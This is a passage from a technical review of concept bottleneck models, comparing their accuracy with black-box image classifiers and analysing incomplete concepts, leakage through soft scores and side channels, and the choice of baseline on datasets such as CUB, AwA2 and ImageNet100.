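| AwA2 | 85 | 92.9 | 100.0 | 92.3 | −7.1 | +7.7 | 0.6 |
| AwA2-Incomplete | 9 | 92.5 | 76.2 | 68.2 | +16.3 | +8.0 | 24.3 |

With the full concept lists, the hard bottleneck is within about a point of the black box on both datasets, but with the reduced lists it falls 17 points behind on birds and 24 on animals.

On AwA2-Incomplete, about 16 points of the 24-point accuracy gap come from information missing from the concepts. Nine yes-or-no concepts have 512 possible combinations, enough to distinguish 50 animals, but some animals share a combination. Even a perfect concept predictor would therefore reach only 76.2%, so better detection could recover at most eight points. The completeness formula, applied to the annotated concepts with a chance level of 2%, gives (76.2 − 2) / (92.5 − 2), or 0.82. This high score corresponds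 to a loss of 16 points after nine tenths of the concepts were removed.

On CUB-Incomplete, by contrast, the true concepts still identify 84.9% of the birds, 20 points more than the black box does, so the split attributes the whole gap to detection error. The completeness formula gives about 1.3, because the annotations contain species information that the black box failed to extract from the photographs. The individual concepts were only slightly harder to detect, with the hard bottleneck's average concept AUC falling from 97.8% with 112 concepts to 97.0% with 22.

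The loss is probably larger because the shorter list has less redundancy. With 112 concepts, a vector with three or four mistakes is often still closest to the right species, but with 22, one mistake can turn it into the vector of another species. If a model detected each concept correctly 97% of the time and its mistakes were independent, it would get all 22 values right for only 51% of birds. Real mistakes tend to occur together, so this is only a rough illustration.

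Missing information also explains some of the decline on CUB, even though the split shows a negative number for it. A linear classifier can separate any set of distinct yes-or-no vectors when each belongs to one species, so a true-concept accuracy of 84.9% suggests that the 200 species now have only about 170 different vectors between them. Removing the concepts lowered the bottleneck's accuracy by 22 points and true-concept accuracy by 15. Subtraction leaves seven points for the loss of redundancy, which is probably too few, because species with the same vector are likely to look alike and the original model must already have confused some of them. If the shared vectors had affected correctly and incorrectly identified birds equally, they would have lowered the bottleneck's accuracy from 69.6% to about 59%, and the loss of redundancy would account for the remaining 11 points.

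When Marcou and colleagues removed concepts, the black box's accuracy on birds fell from 68.6% to 64.8%, even though it never uses concepts. The probable cause is the size of its hidden layer, which they set to the number of concepts plus 20. The layer shrank from 132 units to 42, which is small for 200 species. Koh and colleagues had found that removing the narrow layer from their black-box model made no significant difference, but they kept 112 concepts. On AwA2, the layer shrank from 105 units to 29 and accuracy fell by only 0.4 points, perhaps because there are just 50 classes. Measured against the wider black box, the gap on CUB-Incomplete would be 20.7 points instead of 16.9.

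These results come from one selection of concepts per dataset. The three training runs show how much accuracy varies with the random starting point, but not with the choice of 22 or nine concepts. A person choosing concepts deliberately would probably keep a more useful set than a random draw would.

### Why the training scheme matters

Espinosa Zarlenga varied the number of concepts more gradually, training soft bottleneck models on CUB. As the number of concepts fell, task accuracy declined more steeply in models that limit leakage, such as independently trained ones, than in models that allow it. With 22 concepts, the independently trained model reached 47.6%, close to the 47.9% that Marcou and colleagues report for a hard bottleneck. The two studies share an author, a concept list and a type of backbone, so their agreement is more a successful repetition than independent confirmation.

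If the list has no concept for wing colour, an independently trained label predictor cannot learn what wing colour implies about the species. A jointly trained model can leak some of that information through the score for breast colour, so it loses less accuracy. If accuracy stays flat as concepts are removed, the model may be passing on the missing information in another way, so a flat curve is not evidence that the remaining concepts are sufficient. A deliberate side channel can have the same effect. Adding 500 unrestricted units to the bottleneck raised accuracy at 22 concepts to 73.3%.

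Espinosa Zarlenga also points out that models with automatically discovered concepts tend to be less accurate than black boxes, and infers that their concept sets lack information. This inference is uncertain because poor concept detection could produce the same gap, and accuracy given the true concepts can't be measured when nobody has annotated them.

### A task with a known rule

On real photographs, nobody knows the exact rule that connects concepts to labels. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, avoided this problem by inventing one. Their models classify pictures of cartoon robots as "Glorps" or "Drents". Each robot gets a score from its body parts:

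$$s = 6(\text{mouth} + \text{body} + \text{head} + \text{antennae} + \text{ears}) + 8\,\text{feet} - 3\,\text{knees} - 2\,\text{elbows} - 16.5.$$

Every term is 1 or 0. The mouth term is 1 if the mouth is closed, the body and head terms if they are round, the ears term if they are triangular, and the feet term if they are pointy. The other three terms are 1 if the robot has those features. A robot is a Glorp with probability 1/(1 + e^(−4.2s)), so a positive score nearly always means Glorp and a negative one Drent. Someone who knew every feature would classify 99% of robots correctly.

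The pictures show ten kinds of foot, five pointy and five flat. Only six kinds appear in the training pictures, while all ten appear in equal numbers in the test pictures. Skirzyński and colleagues trained one bottleneck with seven correct concepts, including whether the feet are pointy. They trained another with the list an annotator might write after looking at the training pictures, which replaces the pointy-feet concept with a separate concept for each of the six foot types seen there. The black box reached 88% accuracy.

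| Concept set | Before correction (%) | After full correction (%) | After correction, familiar feet (%) | After correction, new feet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct concepts (7) | 84.5 | 92.0 | 93 | 91 |
| Six familiar foot types (12) | 77.6 | 85.7 | 92 | 77 |

Correcting every concept raises the first bottleneck's accuracy to about four points above the black box's, but the second stays about two points below it. In 40% of the test pictures, the robot has an unfamiliar kind of foot, so the true answer to all six foot questions is "no". An expert who corrects every concept still can't tell the model whether those feet are pointy or flat.

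If we treat accuracy after full correction as true-concept accuracy, the split isolates the effect of the missing concept:

| Concept set | Missing information | Detection | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct concepts | −4.0 | +7.5 | 3.5 |
| Six familiar foot types | +2.3 | +8.1 | 10.4 |

The gap is 6.9 points wider with the second list, and missing information accounts for 6.3 of those points. This evidence is clearer than that from the bird and animal datasets because the labels describe each individual robot and the researchers know which fact is missing.

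Even the seven "correct" concepts are slightly incomplete, because they omit elbows, which the rule uses. In about 16% of robots, the elbows determine whether the score is above or below zero. Someone who knew only the seven concepts could do little better than guess on these robots, which limits accuracy to about 93%. The corrected bottleneck reaches 92.0%, close to that limit.

The list of six foot types is complete for the training pictures, where every robot has one of the six and the model can learn which are pointy. It becomes incomplete only when new feet appear, so a completeness score computed on data like the training set would not have revealed the problem. The black box was not trained on the new feet either, but the features it could use were not limited to the listed foot types.

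The experiment also shows why adding a relevant concept can lower accuracy. Knees are part of the rule, but the pictures are only 32 by 32 pixels and the concept predictor detects knees no better than chance. When Skirzyński and colleagues forced the weight on knees to zero, the bottleneck became more accurate before correction because it no longer relied on guesses. Full correction then added only one or two points, compared with about eight for the model without this restriction. Knees are therefore worth including only if someone will correct the model's predictions of them.

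Corrections help less when the person making them is sometimes wrong. With a simulated expert who was right about each concept 80% of the time, correcting every concept gave the bottleneck 86.0% accuracy with the correct concepts and 80.5% with the six foot types, both below the black box. Correcting at most one concept per robot worked better, giving 88.6% and 81.8%, because each further correction could introduce another mistake.

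Designs that let more information past the concepts didn't fully solve the problem. With the six types of foot, a concept embedding model reached 85.8% before correction, eight points more than the ordinary bottleneck, but it remained slightly below the black box even after full correction. Its embeddings encoded the shape of new feet, but in a form its label predictor had never learned to use. A classifier trained on the embeddings of robots with new feet distinguished pointy from flat 99% of the time, while classifiers trained on familiar feet were right only 30% to 90% of the time on the new ones.

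The bottlenecks did worst when the researchers automated the choice or labelling of concepts. When a language model chose the concepts, correcting all the concept predictions lowered accuracy from 72.7% to 64.1%. When CLIP labelled the annotator's list, correction lowered accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%. To find out why, Skirzyński and colleagues replaced each score with the model's own yes-or-no answer, which left the concept predictions unchanged. Accuracy fell by a similar amount, so these models had been relying on leaked information in the exact scores.

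## Soft scores, embeddings and side channels that win accuracy back

A bottleneck model with poor concepts can still come close to a black box in accuracy if its label predictor receives more than the concepts. The extra information may come from the exact values of soft concept scores, from vectors that replace the scores, or from a path that bypasses the concepts. But users can then no longer trace every prediction to the named concepts, and correcting a concept may have little effect or even make the prediction worse.

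### What a continuous score carries

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues demonstrated leakage with two concepts that carried no information about the label. The task was to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, and the concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". The researchers left every 4 and 5 out of the data, so both concepts were always absent and a predictor given their true values could only guess. They trained a concept predictor without the odd-or-even labels, froze it, and trained a label predictor on its scores. The label predictor reached 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

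Both answers should have been "no" for every picture, but the scores still varied with the shape of the digit. The score for "is a 4" had a correlation of −0.72 with a picture's position along the direction in pixel space in which the pictures differ most. A predictor given only that position was right 86% of the time. Keeping the labels away from the concept predictor therefore doesn't prevent leakage, because its scores can preserve information about the picture that a later layer can use.

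Parisini and colleagues measure the two forms of leakage described earlier with a concepts-task leakage score and an interconcept leakage score. In the digit example, the true concepts carry no information about the label, so 69% accuracy on an evenly split yes-or-no question requires at least 0.11 bits of leakage. Parisini and colleagues report that their scores strongly predict how a model behaves under interventions. Computing the scores requires annotated concepts and an estimate of mutual information, which is hard to get when each concept is a long vector.

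Meaningless concepts can give a label predictor the information it needs in the same way. Mahinpei and colleagues drew random planes through the space of pixel values and defined each concept by which side of a plane an image lay on. They then compared a label predictor given the true yes-or-no values with one given a concept predictor's continuous scores.

| Random concepts | True yes-or-no values (%) | Continuous scores (%) |
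|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8 | 59.2 |
| 10 | 73.3 | 82.7 |
| 100 | 78.3 | 92.4 |

A black box reached 99% accuracy on this task, so the bottleneck with 100 meaningless concepts had a gap of only about 7 points. That gap splits into about +21 points for missing information and −14 for detection.

The gap can also change while the concepts stay the same. In a synthetic task with three concepts, the black box reached 99.3% accuracy and a predictor given the true concepts reached 74.5%. A sequentially trained bottleneck with unbounded scores reached 95.9%, 3.4 points below the black box. Squeezing the scores into the range from zero to one distorted the leaked information, which lowered the bottleneck's accuracy to 89.5% and widened the gap to 9.8 points.

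### Joint training with a missing concept

Joint training rewards leakage, which happens only by accident in sequential training. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives the example of a model with the concepts "fur" and "tail", which cats and dogs share. If the model scores both concepts at 0.95 for every animal, and training then lowers "tail" to 0.90 for cats and "fur" to 0.90 for dogs, every concept prediction still rounds to the right answer. With the usual logarithmic loss, the concept loss rises by about 0.05 per picture, but the label loss can fall by up to 0.69, which is the loss from guessing between two equally common animals.

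Mahinpei and colleagues tested joint training on a task with three independent yes-or-no facts, where the label is "yes" if at least two of them hold. Any two facts determine the label when they agree, which happens half the time. Otherwise the model must guess, so two facts alone allow at most 75% accuracy. Yet a joint bottleneck with only those two concepts exceeded 90%. Each of its scores predicted the missing fact with an AUC of about 0.75, where a score that carried only its own concept would give 0.5. Adding a spare unit for the missing fact didn't help much. The unit didn't reliably capture the fact, and the two concept scores still predicted it with an AUC of almost 0.7.

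On CUB, Havasi and colleagues measured concept accuracy more strictly than usual, counting a bird as correct only if the model got all 112 class-level concepts right.

| Bottleneck on CUB | Task accuracy (%) | All concepts right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 72.8 | 48.1 |
| Soft, joint, λ = 1 | 75.4 | 47.7 |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 82.7 | 47.9 |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 82.1 | 0.1 |
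| Hard | 79.5 | 68.0 |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.7 | 81.4 |

Lowering λ from 1 to 0.1 raised task accuracy by 7 points without improving the concepts. With λ = 0.01, the model named 82% of the birds correctly but almost never predicted every concept correctly. Correcting concepts at test time lowered the accuracy of the sequential and joint soft models. They still misidentified birds when every concept was correct, because the corrections had removed leaked information.

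### Hard values and chains of concepts

Rounding each concept to yes or no removes what the decimals carry. Havasi and colleagues identify two reasons why hard bottlenecks then fall behind soft ones. The concepts may lack information, and a model that predicts each concept separately may produce impossible combinations, such as an animal with both fur and scales. Their autoregressive bottleneck addresses the second problem by predicting the concepts in order, each one given the image and all the earlier answers:

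$$p(c \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} p(c_k \mid x, c_1, \dots, c_{k-1}).$$

On CUB this added 2.2 points to the hard model's task accuracy and brought it within a point of the best soft model. Correcting concepts also worked well. The model samples many complete concept lists and gives more weight to those that make the correction likely, so correcting one concept can revise the others.

The two figures for the autoregressive model are almost identical, which is consistent with CUB's class-level labels encoding the species. Once a few concepts have narrowed the bird down to one species, the model can fill in the rest of that species' concepts. A task without a fixed concept list for each class provides better evidence for the method. Havasi and colleagues predicted a warning score for hospital patients from 22 concepts, such as "severe fever", that fully determine the score. The hard model reached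 46.6%, the best soft joint model 48.0%, and the autoregressive model 48.5%.

Other differences between the models confound the CUB table's comparison of hard and soft bottlenecks. The hard model and the soft independent model train their concept predictors on the same objective, yet the hard model got the full list of concepts right 20 percentage points more often. It trained for 150 passes through the data instead of 60, which probably explains much of that gap. It also had a larger label predictor.

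Hard values can leak too, as the random planes showed. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models*, attribute this to irrelevant concepts that together reveal the class. They replace the trained label predictor with a fixed table of which concepts count towards each class, so two classes with the same list always get the same score. But they also train the concept layer to predict only the concepts listed for the correct class. This encourages the network to recognise the class and then output its list, as models can do on CUB.

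### Two vectors for each concept

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, widened the bottleneck instead of narrowing it. For each concept, their network computes two vectors from the image, one for "present" and one for "absent", along with a probability that the concept is present. The label predictor receives a mixture:

$$\hat{\mathbf c}_i = \hat p_i\, \hat{\mathbf c}_i^{+} + (1 - \hat p_i)\, \hat{\mathbf c}_i^{-}.$$

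A user who corrects the concept sets its probability to one or zero, which selects one of the two vectors. Both vectors come from the image, so a crow's "black wings" vector can still differ from a raven's after the correction. During training, the method corrects a random quarter of the concepts so that the label predictor learns to respond to corrections.

With incomplete concepts, these models were up to 45 points more accurate than bottlenecks with one score per concept. They matched or exceeded networks trained without concepts. They also responded well to corrections, unlike the leaky soft models that Havasi and colleagues tested.

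A user still sees only the probabilities, while the label predictor works from the vectors. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that the "white wings" vectors for birds of the same species lie close together. They also trained a model on 28 of CUB's concepts and used its vectors to predict the other 84 with 94.3% accuracy. They took this result as a sign that the vectors are meaningful, but it also fits the definition of leakage between concepts. Part of the accuracy is legitimate, because the true values of 28 class-level concepts already reveal much about the rest.

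The models lost little accuracy when a user set a few concepts to the wrong value. The researchers suggest that the wrongly selected vectors still carry useful information about the label. This limits the harm from users' mistakes, but it means that the stated concepts don't fully control the prediction.

### Paths around the concepts

A hybrid bottleneck adds unnamed units to the concept scores, and the label predictor uses both. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that correcting concepts had little effect on such models' accuracy. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) add the extra path after training, which keeps its contribution separate from that of the concepts. They take a trained network and find a direction in its features for each concept, for example by separating 50 pictures with stripes from 50 without. An image's concept scores measure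 how far its features lie along these directions, and a sparse linear layer turns the scores into a label. The hybrid version freezes this bottleneck and adds a second linear layer that uses all the features to correct the bottleneck's errors.

| Dataset | Original network (%) | Post-hoc bottleneck (%) | Hybrid (%) | Gap without the extra path | Gap with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.8 | 77.7 | 87.1 | 11.1 | 1.7 |
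| CIFAR-100 | 70.1 | 52.0 | 68.0 | 18.1 | 2.1 |
| CUB | 61.2 | 58.8 | 61.0 | 2.4 | 0.2 |

On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the extra path recovered 16 of the 18 missing accuracy points without changing the concepts or their weights.

A little algebra shows why the hybrid's small gap can't count as evidence for the concepts. Let z be the features, P the matrix that turns them into concept scores, W the weights on those scores and R the weights of the extra path. Leaving out constants, the hybrid computes

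$$W P z + R z = (WP + R)\,z.$$

On the CIFAR datasets, the original model is a linear probe, a single layer V that computes Vz. If training sets R to V − WP, the hybrid also computes exactly Vz. This works for any P, even a random one, so the gap can shrink to zero whatever the concepts are. Any remaining gap reflects how well the extra layer learned. Even without the extra layer, a meaningless bottleneck might be accurate, which is why *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests random concept projections.

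Yuksekgonul and colleagues measured how the extra path affects a user's ability to correct the model by editing it. In one of their cases, every training picture of a table also showed a dog, but the test pictures of tables did not. Removing the weight that connects "dog" to "table", and rescaling the other weights, should stop the model from relying on dogs. Across ten such cases, this kind of edit raised accuracy by 9.3 points in the plain bottleneck and by 5.8 in the hybrid, whose extra path still carried information about the removed concept. When 30 volunteers chose which concepts to remove in a similar set of cases, the gains were 9.9 and 9.4 points. The extra path therefore makes edits less effective in some cases, but not consistently.

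### Measuring reliance on the side channel

Havasi and colleagues built a side channel of up to 100 unnamed binary units that the user can switch off. A small network can predict the units' values from the concepts alone. With incomplete concepts, a hard autoregressive model with this channel was about as accurate as a leaky soft model, but with the channel off it did no better than a hard model that never had one. The soft model evidently leaked roughly the same information as the channel carries.

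They also use the channel to estimate a completeness score, I(y; c) / I(y; c, x), the share of the available information about the label that the concepts contain. In *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, Debot and Marra object that this score can be high even when a model relies heavily on its side channel, because the model may use the side channel instead of the concepts to get the same information.

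The Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of examples for which the prediction stays the same when the side channel is switched off. Switching it off means replacing its value for the current image with its distribution over the training data, so only the concepts depend on the image. If 600 of 1,000 test predictions stay the same, the score is 60%. The paper that introduced the score uses a bound that places the true value within about 4.3 points of that figure with 95% confidence. The paper's own example gives a margin of two points, which is too narrow.

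Debot and Marra found low scores in side-channel models trained only for accuracy, even when the task was to add two handwritten digits, where the concepts are the digits and are enough to determine the answer. When they added a training penalty for predictions that differed between the two modes, flexible models relied on the concepts and did not need the channel. One linear model that judged whether a face looks young was 84.75% accurate with the penalty and 84.94% without it, and its largest weights moved from unnamed units to concepts such as grey hair. Much of that model's reliance on the side channel had added almost nothing to its accuracy.

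A low score can come from a weak label predictor even when the concepts contain all the information needed to predict the label. For example, a linear label predictor can't express a rule such as "exactly one of two concepts is present", but a side channel can compute that combination and pass it on.

### The argument for benign leakage

Critics of leakage argue that accuracy gained in these ways reveals little about the concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues warn against taking a small drop in accuracy as a sign that the concepts are related to the task. Havasi and colleagues add that a supervisor can't tell whether a leaky model predicts a concept because the concept is present or because its score encodes something else.

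Espinosa Zarlenga replies in a position paper that real concept lists are usually incomplete, so a model without leakage must give up accuracy. The paper calls leakage benign when it meets two conditions. Split each concept's representation into a part $\bar C_i$ that an intervention changes and a remainder $R_i$, and let $R$ be all the remainders together. The first condition is sufficiency:

$$I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C).$$

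The remainder must hold whatever the image reveals about the label beyond the concepts. If no concept describes wingtips, for example, a useful wingtip pattern must be in R. The second condition is localization:

$$I(Y; \bar C_i \mid R_i, \hat C_{-i}) \approx I(Y; C_i \mid C_{-i}).$$

Here the subscript −i means all concepts except the i-th. The condition requires the information a concept adds about the label to be in the part that a user can change. If the remainder already determined the species, $\bar C_i$ would add no information about the label, and the condition would fail for any useful concept.

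To encourage both, Espinosa Zarlenga adds an intervention loss, the ordinary label loss computed after replacing every concept with its true value:

$$\mathcal L_{int} = \mathbb E\big[\mathcal L_y\big(f(g(x \mid C := c)),\, y\big)\big].$$

If the label predictor is flexible enough and interventions leave R intact, the lowest possible value of this loss is H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C). The data fix the first term, so reducing the loss means putting more of the information about Y that C lacks into R. No such proof exists for localization. Espinosa Zarlenga expects it because networks tend to learn simple solutions, and using a concept from its existing location is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere. To support this, Espinosa Zarlenga trained an ordinary network on this loss without any direct concept loss, overwriting 22 of its units with true concept values. Those units learned to predict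 their concepts with an AUC of about 0.81.

The main test is the comparison on CUB with 22 concepts mentioned earlier, where a hybrid bottleneck with 500 extra units, trained with the intervention loss, reached 73.3% and an independent one 47.6%. The average concept AUC was almost the same, at 93.65% for the hybrid and 93.90% for the independent bottleneck. The hybrid also gained accuracy when the researchers corrected its concepts. The two label predictors shared an average of 4.31 of their five largest weights for each species, close to the 4.45 shared by two independent bottlenecks with different random starting points. Without the intervention loss, the hybrid shared only 2.01.

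These results show that a leaky model can detect its concepts, respond to corrections and rank the concepts much as an independent model does. They don't show how much of a prediction comes from the concepts. Concept AUC depends only on the 22 named scores, so it would be the same if the other 500 units determined every answer. The intervention loss trains the model to respond well to corrections, and Debot and Marra point out that a model can do this while relying heavily on a side channel.

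Comparing the largest weights has a similar weakness. Suppose five concepts each have a weight of 3, the 500 extra units each have a weight of 0.1, and every concept and unit has a value of one. The concepts then contribute 15 to the species' score and the extra units contribute 50, even though no extra unit has one of the five largest weights.

The Sidechannel Independence Score would address this by measuring how often predictions stay the same when the channel is turned off. Only changed predictions can affect accuracy, so accuracy can't fall by more than the share of predictions that change. If the hybrid without its channel were no more accurate than the independent bottleneck, turning the channel off would have to change at least 26% of its predictions.

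The test is also a weak example of necessary leakage. The true values of these 22 concepts are enough to identify 84.9% of the birds, more than the hybrid identifies, so the extra units largely make up for errors in detecting the concepts. The nine-concept version of the animal dataset is a better example, because a predictor given perfect concepts is still 16 points less accurate than the black box. Espinosa Zarlenga reports that hybrid and embedding models trained with the intervention loss again responded well to corrections on that dataset. Single-score joint models trained with the same loss started out more accurate than the independent bottleneck but lost accuracy as corrections overwrote the leaked information.

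Even in a hybrid that responds well, correcting a concept normally leaves the extra units unchanged, so they may still reflect the original mistake. Marcou and colleagues address this by modelling concepts and extra units together as correlated Gaussian variables. If the model has learned that a unit tends to be high for birds with red breasts, correcting "red breast" to "no" also lowers that unit. They also train this model with a version of the intervention loss.

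Espinosa Zarlenga finally argues that a partial explanation is still useful, and that an incomplete set of concepts can't fully explain a model's predictions even without leakage. The second claim is doubtful, because a hard bottleneck's concept values completely determine its prediction, even when there are too few concepts to determine the right answer. Someone who wants the most accurate prediction that still responds to corrections has good reason to choose the leaky model, but someone who must check that a diagnosis rests only on the listed findings doesn't, even if the leaky model's accuracy gap is small.

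## Which baseline the bottleneck is compared with

An accuracy gap depends on both models being compared, so a weak black-box baseline can make a bottleneck model's loss of accuracy look small. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compared one bottleneck model with two baselines that used the same backbone. On Places365, a large collection of scene photographs, the bottleneck model was 4.9 points less accurate than one baseline and 5.2 points more accurate than the other.

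### From the same network to the best published one

The closest comparison changes only the training objective. For their black-box baseline, Koh and colleagues kept the bottleneck's network, including the layer with one unit per concept, and switched off the concept loss. This baseline misidentified 17.5% of the birds in CUB. They also trained the backbone without the concept layer, because ordinary image networks have no such narrow layer, and the error was 17.3%, a difference well within the variation between training runs. A network that learned the concepts as a side task had an error of 16.2%. The joint bottleneck's gap would be 3.7 points measured against that network, instead of 2.4 against the black-box baseline.

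Many newer bottleneck models freeze a pretrained backbone and train only the layers above it. Their usual baseline is a linear probe on the same frozen features. This comparison measures the accuracy lost by using concepts, but not the accuracy lost by freezing the backbone. *Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports 67.4% accuracy on CUB for a linear probe on CLIP's ResNet-50. The network that Koh and colleagues fine-tuned on birds reached 82.5%, so a bottleneck that matches the probe could still be 15 points less accurate than a network trained for the task.

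A sparse linear probe uses only a few features for each class. Oikarinen and colleagues gave their probe 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class, the same as their bottleneck, and also reported a dense baseline that uses every feature.

| Dataset | Dense baseline (%) | Sparse baseline (%) | Bottleneck (%) | Gap to dense | Gap to sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.8 | 83.0 | 86.4 | 2.4 | −3.4 |
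| CIFAR-100 | 70.1 | 58.3 | 65.1 | 5.0 | −6.8 |
| CUB | 76.7 | 76.0 | 74.3 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Places365 | 48.6 | 38.5 | 43.7 | 4.9 | −5.2 |
| ImageNet | 76.1 | 74.4 | 72.0 | 4.2 | 2.4 |

Oikarinen and colleagues conclude from the sparse comparison that the bottleneck doesn't reduce accuracy. This baseline is defensible because both models then use about 30 numbers to explain a class. But a raw feature is one output of the backbone, whereas each concept score is a weighted sum of all the outputs, so 30 concept scores can draw on much more of the image than 30 features can. The negative gaps show that concept scores give higher accuracy than the same number of raw features. A user deciding whether to give up an ordinary classifier still needs the dense comparison, in which the bottleneck is less accurate on all five datasets.

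Both sets of baseline figures are still used. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) copies them from Oikarinen and colleagues and emphasises that its model beats the sparse baseline on three of four datasets.

A developer choosing a system to use may care most about how the bottleneck compares with the best published model, whatever its design. That comparison also includes differences in training data, network size and age, as with DeepFace and the early attribute classifiers, so it can't show how much the concepts themselves reduce accuracy.

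### Black-box accuracy on the same birds

Black-box models of CUB differ from one another by more than most bottlenecks differ from their baselines.

| Black-box model | Accuracy on CUB (%) |
|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Yuksekgonul and colleagues | 61.2 |
| Linear probe on CLIP's ResNet-50, Zhao and colleagues | 67.4 |
| ResNet-18, Marcou and colleagues | 68.6 |
| ResNet-18, Oikarinen and colleagues | 76.7 |
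| Inception-v3, Koh and colleagues | 82.5 |

Koh and colleagues' 2020 baseline is nearly 14 points more accurate than the one Marcou and colleagues trained in 2026. That difference is about twice the largest gap Koh and colleagues found between their baseline and any of their bottlenecks. Their joint bottleneck, at 80.1%, is more than 11 points more accurate than the 2026 baseline.

Several choices contribute to the difference. Koh and colleagues used a larger network and larger images (299 pixels wide instead of 224). They also searched over learning rates and regularisation strengths, then retrained the best configuration on all 5,994 training and validation photographs. Marcou and colleagues trained on 4,796 photographs and used one learning rate for every model. Other ResNet-18 results suggest that the type of network explains less than half of the difference. A ResNet-18 trained on CUB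 reached 76.7%, eight points above Marcou and colleagues' ResNet-18 and six below Inception-v3.

Papers that use the same network can still report different baseline accuracies. Oikarinen and colleagues say they used the same backbone for birds as Yuksekgonul and colleagues, but the two groups report accuracies for it that differ by 15 points.

A comparison with a low baseline is still valid if the bottleneck had the same limitations. Marcou and colleagues trained all their models in the same way, so the gaps they report are valid for that setting. But they may not hold for a stronger backbone, because better features could help the black box and the concept predictor by different amounts.

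### Why two linear layers can ignore the concepts

In many recent bottlenecks, one linear layer turns the backbone's features z into concept scores, and a second turns the scores into a label. Leaving out constants, the two layers reduce to one:

$$W_f (W_c z) = (W_f W_c)\, z = W z.$$

Suppose there are two features, z₁ and z₂, and the concept layer computes a = z₁ + z₂ and b = z₁ − z₂. If the best linear probe scores "crow" as 3z₁ + z₂, the label predictor can produce the same score as 2a + b. This is true whether a and b are called "black wings" and "black legs" or "emperors" and "handle".

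Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved how closely a bottleneck with random concept weights can imitate a probe. If there are d features and k random concepts, and the probe has weights w, the average squared error of the best imitation satisfies

$$E(k) \le \lambda_{\max}\left(1 - \frac{k}{d}\right)\lVert w \rVert^2 \quad \text{for } k < d, \qquad E(k) = 0 \quad \text{for } k \ge d.$$

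Here λ_max is the largest variance of the features in any direction. The bound shrinks steadily as concepts are added and reaches zero when there are as many concepts as features. Long concept lists often have more concepts than the backbone has features. Oikarinen and colleagues used 2,202 concepts for Places365 and 4,505 for ImageNet, with a backbone that has 2,048 features. In those models, the bottleneck can't copy the dense probe mainly because the number of weights per class is limited.

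*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* shows the effect on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The researchers replaced the concept list with 2,500 random strings of letters, such as "yeoxs", and then with words from the Wikipedia article on Roman law. Linear bottlenecks with either list exceeded 85% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same backbone reached 91.3%. A bottleneck can therefore come within 6.3 points of the linear probe even when its concepts are unrelated to the images.

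### A non-linear concept layer and its cost

CBM-Suite, the method proposed in the same paper, replaces the single linear concept layer with two layers separated by a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, so the two weight matrices can no longer merge into one. The concept layer learns to reproduce the similarity scores that a vision-language model, such as CLIP, gives to each pair of image and concept name. With this change, using random strings instead of relevant concepts lowered accuracy on ImageNet100 by about 25 points.

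The non-linear layer also lowered accuracy with relevant concepts. To recover some of that accuracy, CBM-Suite uses distillation, which trains one model to imitate another. The bottleneck's last layer learns to imitate the linear probe, using the probe's scores for every class along with the correct labels. For a photograph of a crow, the probe might score "raven" much higher than "teapot" because a raven looks more like a crow.

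| Concept layer on ImageNet100 | Accuracy (%) | Gap to probe | With distillation (%) | Gap to probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 88.0 | 3.3 | 90.4 | 0.9 |
| Non-linear | 82.3 | 9.0 | 85.6 | 5.7 |

Making the concept layer non-linear lowered accuracy by 5.7 points, and distillation recovered a little over three of them. On Places365, distillation raised the non-linear model's accuracy from 33.6% to 35.4%, still 12 points below the probe's 47.3%. Distillation trains only the last layer, so it can't add information to the concept scores. It improves accuracy by using information that was already in the scores but that ordinary training had failed to use.

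The non-linear layer makes the concept names matter more, but random names still give around 60% accuracy, after a drop of 25 points, on a task where guessing gets 1%. One reason is that the target scores are a linear function of the vision-language model's image features. If the concept layer reproduced its targets perfectly, a label predictor with enough concepts could act as a linear probe on those features instead of the backbone's. The paper recommends checking its distilled models for leakage.

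CBM-Suite also includes a test of the concept list that needs no training. It takes the 100 concepts most similar to each image, turns their similarity scores into probabilities, and computes the entropy. Low entropy means that a few concepts stand out. With the vision-language model SAIL, the average entropy on ImageNet100 was 3.66 for relevant concepts, 4.50 for Roman law and 4.57 for random strings, out of a maximum of 4.61. With CLIP, it was 4.479 for relevant concepts and 4.480 for Roman law. On CUB, entropy with CLIP was lower for Roman law (4.42) than for the annotated bird attributes (4.46). The test works well with SAIL but is unreliable with other models.

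### Gaps on matched and mismatched backbones

The most useful results in the paper compare each bottleneck with a probe on the same backbone. The next table has a column for each vision-language model that supplied concept scores for training. All the bottlenecks use the non-linear layer and distillation. The number in brackets is the gap to the probe.

| Backbone (ImageNet100) | Linear probe (%) | CLIP | SAIL | FLAIR | SigLIP |
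|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91.3 | 89.2 (2.1) | 85.6 (5.7) | 87.0 (4.3) | 90.1 (1.2) |
| DINOv2 | 92.7 | 92.2 (0.5) | 89.3 (3.4) | 89.7 (3.0) | 91.7 (1.0) |
| Franca | 94.1 | 93.7 (0.4) | 88.4 (5.7) | 90.1 (4.0) | 93.7 (0.4) |
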